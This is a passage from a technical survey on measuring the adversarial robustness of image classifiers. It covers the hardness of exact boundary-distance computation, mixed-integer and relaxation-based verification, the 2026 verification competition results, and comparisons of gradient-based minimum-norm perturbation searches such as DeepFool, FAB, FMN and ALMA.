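The agreement supports the explanation of why noise fails, but not the model's account of why the boundary is close, which is that the class centres are close together. The paper reaches similar conclusions for more general distributions and curved boundaries, but its theorems for the two balls require inputs spread quite evenly. With 3,072 values per input and h = 0.05, the accuracy bound becomes uninformative if the probability density anywhere exceeds about 94 times that of an evenly filled ball. Natural images probably occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, which would violate this condition by a huge factor.

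The noise results also depend on keeping the noise's total length fixed as the number of input entries, n, grows. If each entry instead receives independent noise of a fixed size, the total length grows like √n and cancels the effect of the dimension. In the two-ball model, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 per entry changes the label about one time in six for all large n.

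## Computing the exact minimum on small networks

None of these theorems gives the boundary distance of a particular trained network at a particular input. For a ReLU network, a solver can in principle compute it exactly, because the network is piecewise linear. A hidden unit is "on" if its ReLU receives a positive number and "off" otherwise. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, every score is a linear function of the input, and finding the nearest label change among the inputs with that pattern is a routine convex problem. The boundary distance is the smallest result over all patterns. But a network with only 100 hidden units can have up to 2^100 patterns, or about 10^30, so no computer can check them one at a time.

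### Why the problem is hard

A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete questions are the hardest in the class, because a fast method for any one would give a fast method for every question in NP. Nobody knows such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

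In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any perturbation within a given radius changes a ReLU network's label. Their theorem extends a 2017 result by Guy Katz and colleagues about linear properties of ReLU networks in general. A perturbed input that changes the label proves a "yes" answer, and anyone can check it by measuring its distance from the original input and running the network on it once.

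To show that the question is as hard as any in NP, they translate a known NP-complete problem, 3SAT, into it. A 3SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses with three terms each, such as "(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c)". The translation works as follows:

- The network has one input entry for each variable. An entry above 1/2 stands for true, and any other entry stands for false.
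- Two ReLUs turn each entry into an exact 0 or 1. If μ is the smallest gap between stored values, then (ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − μ))/μ is 0 when t is at most 0, and 1 when t is at least μ.
- Further ReLUs compute the formula. For values of 0 and 1, "a and b" is ReLU(a + b − 1), for example, and "not a" is 1 − a.
- The network gives the label 1 to inputs that satisfy the formula and 0 to the rest, except that the point with every entry equal to 1/2 always gets 0.

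An l-infinity ball of radius 1/2 around that point covers the whole box, so it contains a label change exactly when some choice of values satisfies the formula. The same result holds for the other norms and for targeted changes.

Deciding the opposite claim, that no label change exists within the radius, is coNP-complete, and no general method is known for giving short proofs of such claims. Proving a lower bound on the distance may therefore require an enormous calculation, even though a single perturbed image with a changed label is enough to prove an upper bound.

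A small addition to the construction shows that even approximating the distance is hard. The network now also gives the label 1 whenever the first entry equals 1. The boundary distance is μ if the formula can be satisfied, because the entries need to move by only μ to either side of 1/2, and it is 1/2 if the formula can't be satisfied. A fast method that never underestimated the distance or overestimated it by a factor of 1/(2μ) or more could tell these cases apart and so solve every 3SAT problem. For inputs stored to 16 binary places, this factor is 32,768.

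These are worst-case results about networks built to encode formulas, with internal slopes as steep as 1/μ. Marro and Lombardi chose these networks without considering how likely training is to produce similar ones. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether typical trained networks are hard to analyse, or whether their boundary distances are short or long.

### Writing a ReLU as linear constraints

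A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem in which some variables can take any value and others must be whole numbers. This allows one solver to consider all the on-off patterns together. Let a be the number that a ReLU receives, h its output, and M a number that a can never exceed in size. Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, write the unit as

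h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h ≤ a + M(1 − z), h ≤ Mz,

where z must be 0 or 1. If z = 1, the second and third constraints force h to equal a, and the first then requires a to be at least 0. If z = 0, the first and last force h to equal 0, and the second requires a to be at most 0. So z records whether the unit is on.

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units,

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5), h2 = ReLU(x2 − 0.4),

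and let the current class's lead over its only rival be g = h1 − 2·h2 + 0.1. At (0.6, 0.3) the first unit is on, the second is off, and the lead is 0.5. Inside the box neither unit receives a number larger than 1.5 in size, so M = 1.5 is enough. The l-infinity boundary distance is the solution of

minimise d subject to

- −d ≤ x1 − 0.6 ≤ d and −d ≤ x2 − 0.3 ≤ d
- 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
- the four constraints for h1, with z1, and the four for h2, with z2
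- h1 − 2·h2 + 0.1 ≤ 0.

This network has only four patterns, so we can solve each of them by hand.

| First unit | Second unit | Lead for this pattern | Smallest d |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x1 + x2 − 0.4, at least 0.1 | no label change |
| off | off | 0.1 | no label change |
| on | on | x1 − x2 + 0.4 | 0.35 |
| off | on | 0.9 − 2·x2 | 0.55 |

The distance to the boundary is 0.35, and the smallest perturbation moves the input from (0.6, 0.3) to (0.25, 0.65). The gradient at the starting point gives a first-order estimate of 0.5/2 = 0.25 for this distance, and a direction in which both inputs decrease. Moving in that direction soon switches off the first unit, and the lead never drops below 0.1, so the boundary is never reached.

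A solver avoids listing every pattern by using branch and bound. It first lets each z take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxed problem is easy to solve, and its minimum can't be larger than the true minimum. The solver then fixes one z at 0 in one branch and at 1 in another, solves the relaxed problem in each, and continues splitting. It drops any branch whose relaxed minimum is at least as large as the smallest label-changing perturbation found so far.

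The constant M affects how well this works. With M = 1.5 and z2 = 0.5, the constraints let the second unit output up to 0.65 at the original input, where its real output is 0. The relaxed lead can then be negative without any perturbation, so the first lower bound is 0. If we replace M with the exact range of each unit's input over the box, the bound rises to 0.117. *Mixed-Integer Optimization for Responsible Machine Learning* (Justin, Sun and colleagues, 2025) explains that the strength of this relaxation often predicts a problem's difficulty better than the number of variables does. *FormuEvo* (Yuan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) notes that equivalent encodings can differ in solving time by orders of magnitude.

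### Provably minimal perturbations

A solver can answer the yes-or-no question at a series of radii instead of minimising the distance directly. Suppose a quick search on the example network has found a label change at 0.55. The solver tries 0.275 and proves that there is no label change within that radius, then tries 0.4125 and finds one. Ten such checks narrow the range containing the minimum distance to less than 0.001.

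In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used this method on a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden units, about 20,000 weights and 97% accuracy. Their solver, Reluplex, handles ReLU constraints and originally supported only the l-infinity norm. They extended it to the l1 norm by writing each absolute value as |t| = ReLU(2t) − t, which adds one ReLU for each of the 784 pixels.

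They tested two versions of the network, one trained normally and one trained on perturbed images found by gradient search (adversarial training). For each of ten test images, they tried all nine wrong labels as targets, giving 90 cases for each network and norm. Each search started from a label-changing perturbation that Carlini and Wagner's gradient method had found. The averages in the table cover only the cases the solver finished.

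| Training | Norm | Cases finished | Average distance, gradient method | Average provable minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | l-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Adversarial | l-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 |
| Ordinary | l1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 |
| Adversarial | l1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 |

To measure the effect of adversarial training, the researchers compared the 35 l-infinity cases that the solver finished for both networks. The average provable minimum rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. No later attack can find a closer label change in those cases, to within the search precision of 0.001. But the minimum shrank in seven of the 35 cases, by an average of 12.8%.

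The factor of 4.2 may not hold for the other 55 cases. For the ordinary network, the solver tended to finish the cases with the nearest boundaries. The gradient method's average distance was 0.042 in the finished cases and 0.063 in all 90. Over all cases, finished or not, the average distances to the closest label change found are 0.061 and 0.203, a factor of 3.3. These distances are only upper bounds, so they don't determine the true factor either. Both comparisons still suggest a large improvement on this small network.

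The exact answers also showed that the gradient method's l-infinity distances were about 12% too large on average, and in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the distance the method had found. In the worst cases, the search first moved away from the nearest label change and then settled at a more distant one. A small initial step in the right direction fixed this, but random initial steps did not help much.

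### Lower bounds from relaxation

A solver that stops early can still provide a useful lower bound. Like the Lipschitz bound described earlier, a relaxation gives a radius within which no perturbation can change the label. It replaces the network's exact behaviour with a larger set of possible behaviours that includes it and is easier to analyse. If the current class scores highest throughout the larger set, it also scores highest in the real network.

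Consider all the inputs within some radius, and suppose that a unit then receives numbers between l and u. If l and u have the same sign, the unit is stable: it stays on or stays off, and is linear either way. If l is negative and u is positive, the unit is unstable. The usual linear relaxation then allows any output between the ReLU and the straight line that joins its values at l and u:

max(a, 0) ≤ h ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l).

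For the example network at (0.6, 0.3), three methods give the following guarantees.

| Method | Radius with no label change |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.175 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.278 |
| Linear relaxation, with the second unit split into on and off | 0.35 |

Interval bounds combine the lowest output of the first unit, which needs a low x2, with the highest output of the second, which needs a high x2. No single input produces both. The linear relaxation accounts for both units' dependence on x2, so it gives a tighter bound. Splitting the second unit into its on and off cases makes the answer exact here, because the lead is at least 0.1 when the unit is off and the relaxation is exact when it is on.

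The true distance lies between the lower and upper bounds. If a search has found only the label change at 0.55, and the linear relaxation rules out any change within 0.278, the distance to the boundary is between 0.278 and 0.55. A better search can lower the upper bound, and more splitting can raise the lower bound until the two meet.

A complete verifier always reaches an answer given enough time, whereas an incomplete one may fail to prove a true claim. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) write in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that the leading tools combine the two, using relaxations to speed up branch and bound. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) point out in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that the computation needed for a complete check is exponential in the number of unstable units. This number grows with the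 radius. In the example network, both units are stable at any radius up to 0.1, so the problem is linear there and needs no splitting.

Relaxations designed for l-infinity perturbations are much weaker for l2. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, attribute part of this weakness to enclosing a round set of possible values in a box. The corners of a box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 28 times for n = 784. Semidefinite relaxations, which can describe round sets, are tighter but require too much computation for networks with more than about 10,000 units. Linear bounds scale to millions of units.

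Chiu and colleagues preserve the ellipsoid that the weight matrix makes from the l2 ball, and replace the full semidefinite conditions with ones that take less computation. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, this increased the share of images proved robust by 17% to 57.5% over earlier methods, and by up to 63.5% with branch and bound. The networks were not specially trained to limit their Lipschitz constants, though earlier l2 methods needed such training to give tight results.

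### What verifiers can do in 2026

An annual competition gives the best overall picture of complete verification. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools, most of them running on a single graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. The easiest networks have five inputs and 300 hidden units and advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Three tools settled all 186 questions about these networks within the limit of 116 seconds per question. When researchers first posed these questions, some computations took days and others never finished.

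Image classifiers are harder to verify. For two networks with 17 and 19 convolutional layers, trained on the 100-class photograph collection CIFAR-100, the best tool settled 160 of 200 cases within 100 seconds each. The tool's developers also proposed this test, and they excluded images that a basic relaxation could already verify, so the tool would settle a larger share of an ordinary test set. But the networks were also trained using that relaxation, which makes a network easier to verify.

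The competition report also describes a larger test of six seven-layer convolutional networks, with 10,000 test images for each. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds per image. An undecided image may or may not have an error within the radius, so the true share of images without one lies between the proved share and the proved and undecided shares combined.

| Images | l-infinity radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Proved | Undecided | True share |
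|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0–72.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3–74.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 35.5–36.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 34.6–35.9% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 27.8–30.2% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 28.4–32.4% |

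Each row gives one point on a robustness curve, with limits on the possible error. For the networks tested at 8/255, the limits are only 1.3 percentage points apart. For the two tested at 2/255, the ranges between the limits overlap so much that we can't tell which is more robust.

These networks were also trained in a way designed to make proofs easier, which lowered their accuracy somewhat. Melis and colleagues say that networks with adversarial training alone are hard to verify. Carlini and colleagues found their adversarially trained network much easier to analyse than an ordinary network with no robustness training.

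The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty because the allowed perturbations also matter. One set of questions in the competition concerns VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of these questions allow only a single pixel to change. The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers, but their questions allow every pixel to change by 1/255.

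When a perturbation may change only a few pixels but by any amount, the main obstacle is the number of pixel sets. A 784-pixel image of a digit has 80 million sets of three pixels and about 3 × 10^14 sets of six. *FocusBranch* (2026) reports proofs for 2,799 of 3,189 candidate cases with three to six changed pixels. The time limit was 30 minutes per case, or an hour for the largest network. The success rate was 99.8% for three pixels and 98.8% for four.

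Checking a whole set of images can also take hours, even on small networks. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen used a mixed-integer solver on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and reduced the average total time from 13 hours to 5 by verifying similar images together.

The guarantees also depend on the software. The winning tool settled 3,164 cases in the main part of the competition, with one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, but another tool had 94 such answers. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while real networks run with limited precision. Ladner and colleagues warn that a counterexample very close to the boundary can get different labels from different implementations. A minimal perturbation always ends at the boundary, so this problem can affect any exact distance.

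### How close heuristic searches come to the exact distance

Marro and Lombardi used exact distances to test how accurate faster methods are. They trained 18 small networks, using three designs on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10, each with ordinary training and with two kinds of adversarial training. The networks had about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. With ordinary training, their accuracy was 90% to 96% on MNIST but only 48% to 56% on CIFAR-10.

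For about 2,300 test images from each collection, the researchers ran seven heuristic methods (six gradient searches and random noise) and kept the smallest perturbation found that changed the label. They then computed the exact l-infinity distance with MIPVerify, a mixed-integer solver. The whole process took about 45,000 hours of processor time. Repeating the heuristic searches with faster settings took about eight hours on a desktop computer. They published all the perturbed images as the UG100 dataset.

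| Images | Settings | Average overestimate | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | slow | 4.09% | 0.992 |
| MNIST | fast | 4.65% | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | slow | 2.21% | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | fast | 2.04% | 0.998 |

R² measures how well a straight-line formula predicts the exact distance from the heuristic one, where 1 is a perfect prediction. A value above 0.99 means most of the overestimate is systematic, so a simple correction can remove much of it. Such a value doesn't limit the error for any single image. R² also tends to be high when the distances vary widely, so it is less informative than the average overestimate.

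Using several methods together probably explains much of the improvement over the 12% average error that Carlini and colleagues found for one method. The tasks also differed, since Marro and Lombardi accepted any new label, while Carlini and colleagues required a particular one. A failed search for one target matters less if another label is just as close. Not all seven methods were necessary, since the best combination of three gave an average R² between 0.935 and 0.993, depending on the images and settings.

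The averages leave out the images for which the solver could not prove an exact minimum, about 12% of the MNIST cases and 16% of the CIFAR-10 cases. The searches may have done worst on those images, because a complicated boundary could make it harder both to find a small perturbation and to prove that one is the minimum. The study doesn't settle this, because measuring a search's error requires the exact distance.

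It is uncertain whether the overestimate is also small for large networks. The result held across 18 networks with different designs and training, but VGG-16 has over 1,700 times as many parameters as the largest of them, and a deeper network can have far more linear pieces where a search can stop too early. The photograph classifiers in the study were also much less accurate than the networks people use in practice.

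Other results show that gradient searches can miss label changes. The competition includes synthetic networks built to contain counterexamples that such searches rarely find. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) searches a ball of fixed radius for the smallest lead, using a method that represents each ReLU exactly. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, this method found inputs with markedly smaller leads than projected gradient descent, a standard gradient search, did. The comparison uses one gradient search instead of the seven behind the UG100 figures, so it doesn't contradict them, but it shows that a single standard search can leave a substantial gap between the lead it finds and the smallest one.

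For a large network with ordinary training, the provable lower bounds are usually too weak to show how large this gap is.

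## Estimating the distance with gradient search

For large networks, exact solvers are too slow and provable lower bounds are usually too loose, so most published distances come from gradient searches. A gradient search uses the derivatives of the scores to move an input step by step towards a different label, then returns the closest input it found that has a different label. The distance to that input is only an upper bound on the boundary distance, as Scionis and colleagues note. If the search finds no label change, it gives no bound.

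The label has no useful gradient, so each method must handle the label constraint another way. Most use the margin, written g(x) here, which falls below zero when the label changes.

### A penalty with a fixed weight

Carlini and Wagner add the constraint to the objective. For a target label t, their method minimises

‖r‖₂² + C·max(s(x + r), 0),

where max(s, 0) is the score-difference loss described earlier, and C is its weight. To stay inside the box, the method writes each pixel as (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1 for every w, and searches over w. Each step moves w against the gradient of the objective. After many steps, the method changes C and starts the descent again.

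The weight C needed to reach the boundary depends on the network and the input. For a linear score difference whose gradient has length G, the minimiser reaches a boundary at distance d only if C is at least 2d/G. For the toy classifier at (0.6, 0.3) with target B, this threshold is 2 × 0.212/1.414 = 0.3. Multiplying all the scores by 10 lowers the threshold to 0.03 without moving any boundary.

In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) ran the method on MNIST digits and found that the best C ranged from 2^(−11) to 2^5, a factor of about 65,000. Networks with adversarial training often needed larger values of C. This may be because they have longer distances and flatter scores, both of which raise the threshold in the formula.

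As shown earlier, a weight larger than necessary can lead to a longer perturbation, so the method tries many weights, which takes a long time. Rony and colleagues needed over 35 hours to search around 1,000 ImageNet photographs with this method, and less than ten minutes with their own. A long search can also fail to change the label. On an MNIST network trained with interval bounds, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner's method changed the label of only 4.63% of the images after 90,000 gradient computations per image. Five of the six other methods they tried changed the label of more than 93%.

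### Repeated linear steps

DeepFool, the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, has no weight to choose. It treats the network as linear around the current point, applies the exact formula for the distance to a flat boundary, moves there, and repeats until the label changes. With g_k for the current class's lead over class k, each step picks the class with the smallest g_k/‖∇g_k‖₂ and makes the update

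x ← x − g_k(x)·∇g_k(x)/‖∇g_k(x)‖₂².

According to the paper, this greedy procedure may not converge to the minimal perturbation. One reason is that, after the first step, it searches for the boundary nearest to its current position rather than to the original input. It also stops at the first point where the label changes, which may lie well past the boundary.

A search can land exactly on the boundary without finding the nearest boundary point. For example, suppose a classifier with two classes and unbounded inputs has the margin g = 1 − x1·x2. At (1, 0) the margin is 1 and its gradient is (0, −1), so DeepFool moves to (1, 1). The margin there is zero and the distance from the starting point is 1, but the nearest boundary point is (1.38, 0.72), at a distance of 0.818. The perturbation (0, 1) is at 45 degrees to the line of the gradient at (1, 1), whereas a minimal perturbation would be parallel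 to the gradient at the point where it reaches the boundary.

SuperDeepFool, from Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, corrects the angle. Once DeepFool has found a label change with the perturbation r, the method computes the gradient w of the margin at x + r and replaces r with its projection onto w:

r ← (r·w/‖w‖₂²)·w.

DeepFool then continues from the new point. In the example, the projection moves the search from (1, 1) to (1.5, 0.5), which still has the original label. The search next reaches the boundary at distances of 0.851, 0.823 and 0.819.

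The correction matters most in complex networks. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the researchers measured the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient at the perturbation's endpoint. This cosine should be 1.

| Network | DeepFool | SuperDeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet (small) | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 0.21 | 0.80 |

On the largest of these networks, the median distance fell from 0.26 to 0.09, while the number of gradient computations rose from 14 to 25. SuperDeepFool can still return a perturbation larger than the minimum, because a boundary point can satisfy the angle condition without being the nearest one.

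### DeepFool's distances from 2015

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used DeepFool to estimate the smallest perturbations that change the labels of six networks of the time. They divided the length of each perturbation by the length of its image and averaged over the test images. The table compares these averages with 1/√n, the scale that theorems predict for networks with random weights.

| Network | Images | Relative distance | 1/√n | Ratio |
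|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 0.20 | 0.036 | 5.6 |
| Fully connected | MNIST | 0.11 | 0.036 | 3.1 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 1.7 |
| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 0.023 | 0.018 | 1.3 |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.0026 | 1.0 |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.0026 | 0.7 |

The photograph classifiers come within a factor of two of the prediction, but this agreement does not test the theorem. The theorem contains an unspecified constant, so ratios of 0.7 and 5.6 are both compatible with it. It also assumes random weights, and these networks were trained. A proper test would change only the resolution, but the three collections differ in much more than the number of pixels. For example, ImageNet has 1,000 classes and the others have ten, and more classes give more chances of a nearby boundary.

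The trend fits less well than the individual values do. From MNIST to ImageNet, the typical relative distance falls by a factor of about 65, while 1/√n falls by a factor of 14.

The measured values are also upper bounds. They were the best available at the time, slightly smaller than those from the penalty method of Szegedy and colleagues. DeepFool was also faster, taking 0.11 seconds per image on the MNIST LeNet, while the penalty method took over 4 seconds. Later searches found label changes at about a third of DeepFool's distance on some larger networks, so the true values for the ImageNet networks could be well below those in the table.

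### Following the boundary

Another way to reduce the distance is to reach the boundary and then move along it towards the original input. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, adapt DeepFool in this way. Their method, FAB, linearises the boundary at the current point x_i and projects two points onto the resulting hyperplane: x_i itself and the original input x. The next point is a weighted average of the two projections,

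x_(i+1) = (1 − α)·proj(x_i) + α·proj(x).

The weight α is the distance from x_i to the hyperplane divided by the sum of the distances from x_i and x, up to a fixed maximum. α is small when x_i is close to the boundary, because the linear approximation is accurate near x_i but may be poor near x. The projections satisfy the box constraint exactly, whereas DeepFool leaves it out. The method also steps slightly past the hyperplane to help it cross the boundary.

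After each label change, FAB moves 10% of the way back towards the original input and continues from there. In the example with margin 1 − x1·x2, it moves back from (1, 1) to (1, 0.9), and the next step, without the extra push, reaches (1.09, 0.92). This point is past the boundary, and its distance from the original input is 0.923, down from 1.

Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, start from the other side. Their search begins at an input that already has another label, such as a different photograph, and uses up to ten halvings of the line to the original input to find a point z on the boundary. It then repeatedly chooses the step δ that solves

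minimise ‖z + δ − x‖ subject to g(z) + ∇g(z)·δ = 0, z + δ ∈ [0, 1]^n and ‖δ‖₂² ≤ R.

The equation keeps the search on the linearised boundary, and the limit R keeps each step within the area where the linear approximation is reasonable.

On an adversarially trained MNIST network, this search found a median l2 distance of 1.15, while Carlini and Wagner's older method found 3.24, even though the researchers had tuned the settings of both. Using only the older method would have made this network look almost three times as robust. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the median was 0.72 with this search and 0.75 with Carlini and Wagner's method.

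A boundary walk ends where no small step along the boundary gets closer to the original input. If the boundary has several separate pieces, the starting point determines which piece the search explores, and the search may miss a closer one. Both methods therefore benefit from several starts. FAB restarts from random points at half the shortest distance found so far.

### Changing the radius during the search

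The method that Rony and colleagues proposed in 2018, DDN, keeps the perturbation at a chosen length ε and adjusts that length. Each iteration does three things:

- It moves the perturbation a fixed distance in the direction that increases the cross-entropy loss fastest.
- It multiplies ε by 1 − γ if the current input has a new label, and by 1 + γ if it doesn't.
- It rescales the perturbation to length ε and clips the pixels to the box.

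One success and one failure together multiply the radius ε by 1 − γ², so ε shrinks slowly while the search alternates between the two sides of the boundary. With γ = 0.05, each pair reduces ε by 0.25%.

DDN can overestimate the smallest distance because it uses cross-entropy. At (0.6, 0.3) in the toy classifier, following the cross-entropy of A leads to the boundary with C, at a distance of 0.248. The nearest boundary is the one with B, at a distance of 0.212. The search misses it because at any radius below 0.248, the point with the highest cross-entropy still has the label A, so the search increases the radius again.

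Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extend this approach to the l0, l1 and l-infinity norms and replace cross-entropy with the margin. Until their method, FMN, finds a first label change, it sets the radius from the linear estimate,

ε = ‖r‖ + g(x + r)/‖∇g(x + r)‖*.

In the toy case, this gives 0.212 immediately. From then on, FMN shrinks or expands the radius as DDN does, but with a γ that gradually decreases, which reduces the oscillation. FMN also leaves perturbations shorter than ε unchanged, whereas DDN always stretches them to length ε, which hinders the search in norms that favour changing few pixels.

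FMN stops at a local minimum, where the gradients of the margin and the norm point in opposite directions. It can stop before reaching one if γ decreases too fast or there are too few iterations. When Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues cut FMN's iterations from 1,000 to 100 on the MNIST network trained with interval bounds, its success rate fell from 89% to 68%.

### Adjusting the weight during the search

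Penalty methods are slow mainly because they restart for each weight. Rony and colleagues, in the 2020 paper on augmented Lagrangian methods, instead update the weight at every step. Their method, ALMA, minimises

D(x + r, x) + P(h(x + r)),

where D is the distance, h is the scale-free score difference described earlier, and P is a penalty function. The slope of P at h = 0 is the current multiplier μ. The slope is larger while the label is unchanged (h > 0) and approaches zero once the label has changed. After each evaluation, ALMA makes the update

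μ ← 0.9·μ + 0.1·P′(h),

and then moves r one step against the gradient of the whole objective. The multiplier thus increases until the label changes and decreases afterwards. Ideally, it settles at the value for which the two terms balance exactly at the boundary.

For one MNIST digit, setting μ directly to P′(h), without the averaging in this update, made μ jump to high values. The final perturbation had a length of 2.13, compared with 1.71 with averaging. The method also needs enough steps for the multiplier to settle. On the network trained with interval bounds, ALMA's median distance was four times as large after 100 steps as after 1,000.

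*PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) describes the same idea as a game. One player chooses the perturbation to minimise the weighted sum of length and loss. The other chooses the weight to maximise that sum, which penalises the first player for leaving the label unchanged. The loss is log(1 + e^g), which is smooth everywhere.

Norms such as l1 and l-infinity have kinks where they have no gradient. PDPGD handles them with a proximal step, which minimises the norm plus a penalty for moving away from the current perturbation r. In l1, the standard proximal step moves every entry of r towards zero by the same amount and stops at zero, so entries that barely help to change the label become zero. The search updates the perturbation and the weight together, so if it ends before both have settled, the estimated distance may be too large.

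### Counting changed pixels

The l0 size is harder to minimise because it is constant almost everywhere. Changing an altered pixel from 0.3 to 0.2 makes no difference to the count. A smooth substitute makes gradients useful again, for example

Σ rᵢ²/(rᵢ² + s),

with a small positive s. With s = 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The method σ-zero minimises a smooth count of this kind.

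If s is large, such a substitute gives many small changes a lower value than one large change, although the true count is lower for the single change. If s is very small, the function is almost flat again. The final set of pixels also depends on which pixels the search removes first.

### Comparing the methods

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran seven l2 searches on the same networks. The table gives median distances, with the number of gradient computations per image in brackets.

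| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | MNIST, interval training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 (14) | 0.31 (23) | 5.31 (43) |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.12 (90,000) | 0.21 (82,667) | mostly failed (90,000) |
| DDN | 0.13 (100) | 0.17 (1,000) | 1.46 (1,000) |
| FAB | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (900) | 3.34 (10,000) |
| FMN | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (1,000) | 1.34 (1,000) |
| ALMA | 0.10 (100) | 0.10 (100) | 1.26 (1,000) |
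| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 (25) | 0.09 (37) | 1.37 (52) |

Most of the newer methods roughly agree on the two photograph networks, which had ordinary training, but the estimates for the MNIST network differ by a factor of four.

Papers that introduce a search usually rank it first, as this one does on the photograph networks. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) attempted a neutral comparison. It tested 102 implementations of 20 methods on five CIFAR-10 networks, and the more promising ones on four ImageNet networks. Each search could use at most 2,000 queries per image, where a query is one calculation of the scores or of their gradient.

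The true distances are unknown, so the benchmark takes the smallest distance that any method found for each image. These distances give a best-of-pool robustness curve. Let a be the network's ordinary accuracy, E the radius at which the best-of-pool curve reaches zero, A* the area under that curve, and A the area under the curve of the search in question, up to E. The optimality index of the search is

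(aE − A)/(aE − A*).

It equals 1 if the search matches the best known distance on every image, and 0 if it finds no label change within E.

For the toy classifier and the four inputs of the earlier robustness curve, aE = 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3 and A* = 0.198. If a search finds a distance of 0.248 instead of the true 0.212 for the input (0.6, 0.3), and the exact distances for the other three, its index is 0.91.

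On CIFAR-10, σ-zero was best in l0 with an index of 98.4%, PDPGD in l1 with 93.2%, DDN in l2 with 92.9%, and APGD in l-infinity with 97.6%. APGD is a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size and works at a fixed radius, so the benchmark ran it repeatedly to find the smallest radius at which it succeeded. PDPGD scored only 39.3% in l0. DeepFool was one of the weakest in l2, scoring 40.6% in one software library and 32.3% in another.

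Most of the top methods normalise the gradient so that the length of a step doesn't depend on how steep the scores are. They also shorten their steps as the search goes on.

The implementation mattered as much as the algorithm. In l1 on CIFAR-10, the original version of APGD scored 90.9%, while another library's version scored about 26% because it used its queries on five random starts instead of one. In l2 on ImageNet, the original version, which used cross-entropy, scored 36.2%, while a different implementation, which used the scale-free score difference, scored 95.9%.

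Brendel and colleagues' boundary walk outperformed other attacks in almost every test in their paper, but in *AttackBench* it changed the label of only 38% of CIFAR-10 images in l2. Brendel and colleagues had tuned the settings for each image and started from real images with another label, whereas the benchmark used each library's default settings. A published distance therefore depends on the algorithm, its settings and the code.

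### Thirty robust models in 2026

No single method reached an index of 100%, so combining them may help. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues combined seven methods and applied them to 30 models trained to resist perturbations, 20 on CIFAR-10 and ten on ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each model and norm. The methods were σ-zero, FMN, DDN, ALMA, PDPGD, a simpler variant of PDPGD for l2, and a new version of APGD that adapts its radius as FMN does. Most could also start from five random points, and all could target each of the nine most likely wrong labels.

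A greedy algorithm divided the queries among the searches, at each step giving more to whichever search improved the average index most per extra query. The researchers built the combinations on 17 of the models, with total budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, and tested them on the other 13. At the largest budget, the algorithm used between 8,700 and 10,200 of the 12,000 queries on random restarts and chosen targets, depending on the norm. This is further evidence that a single run often stops at a local minimum.

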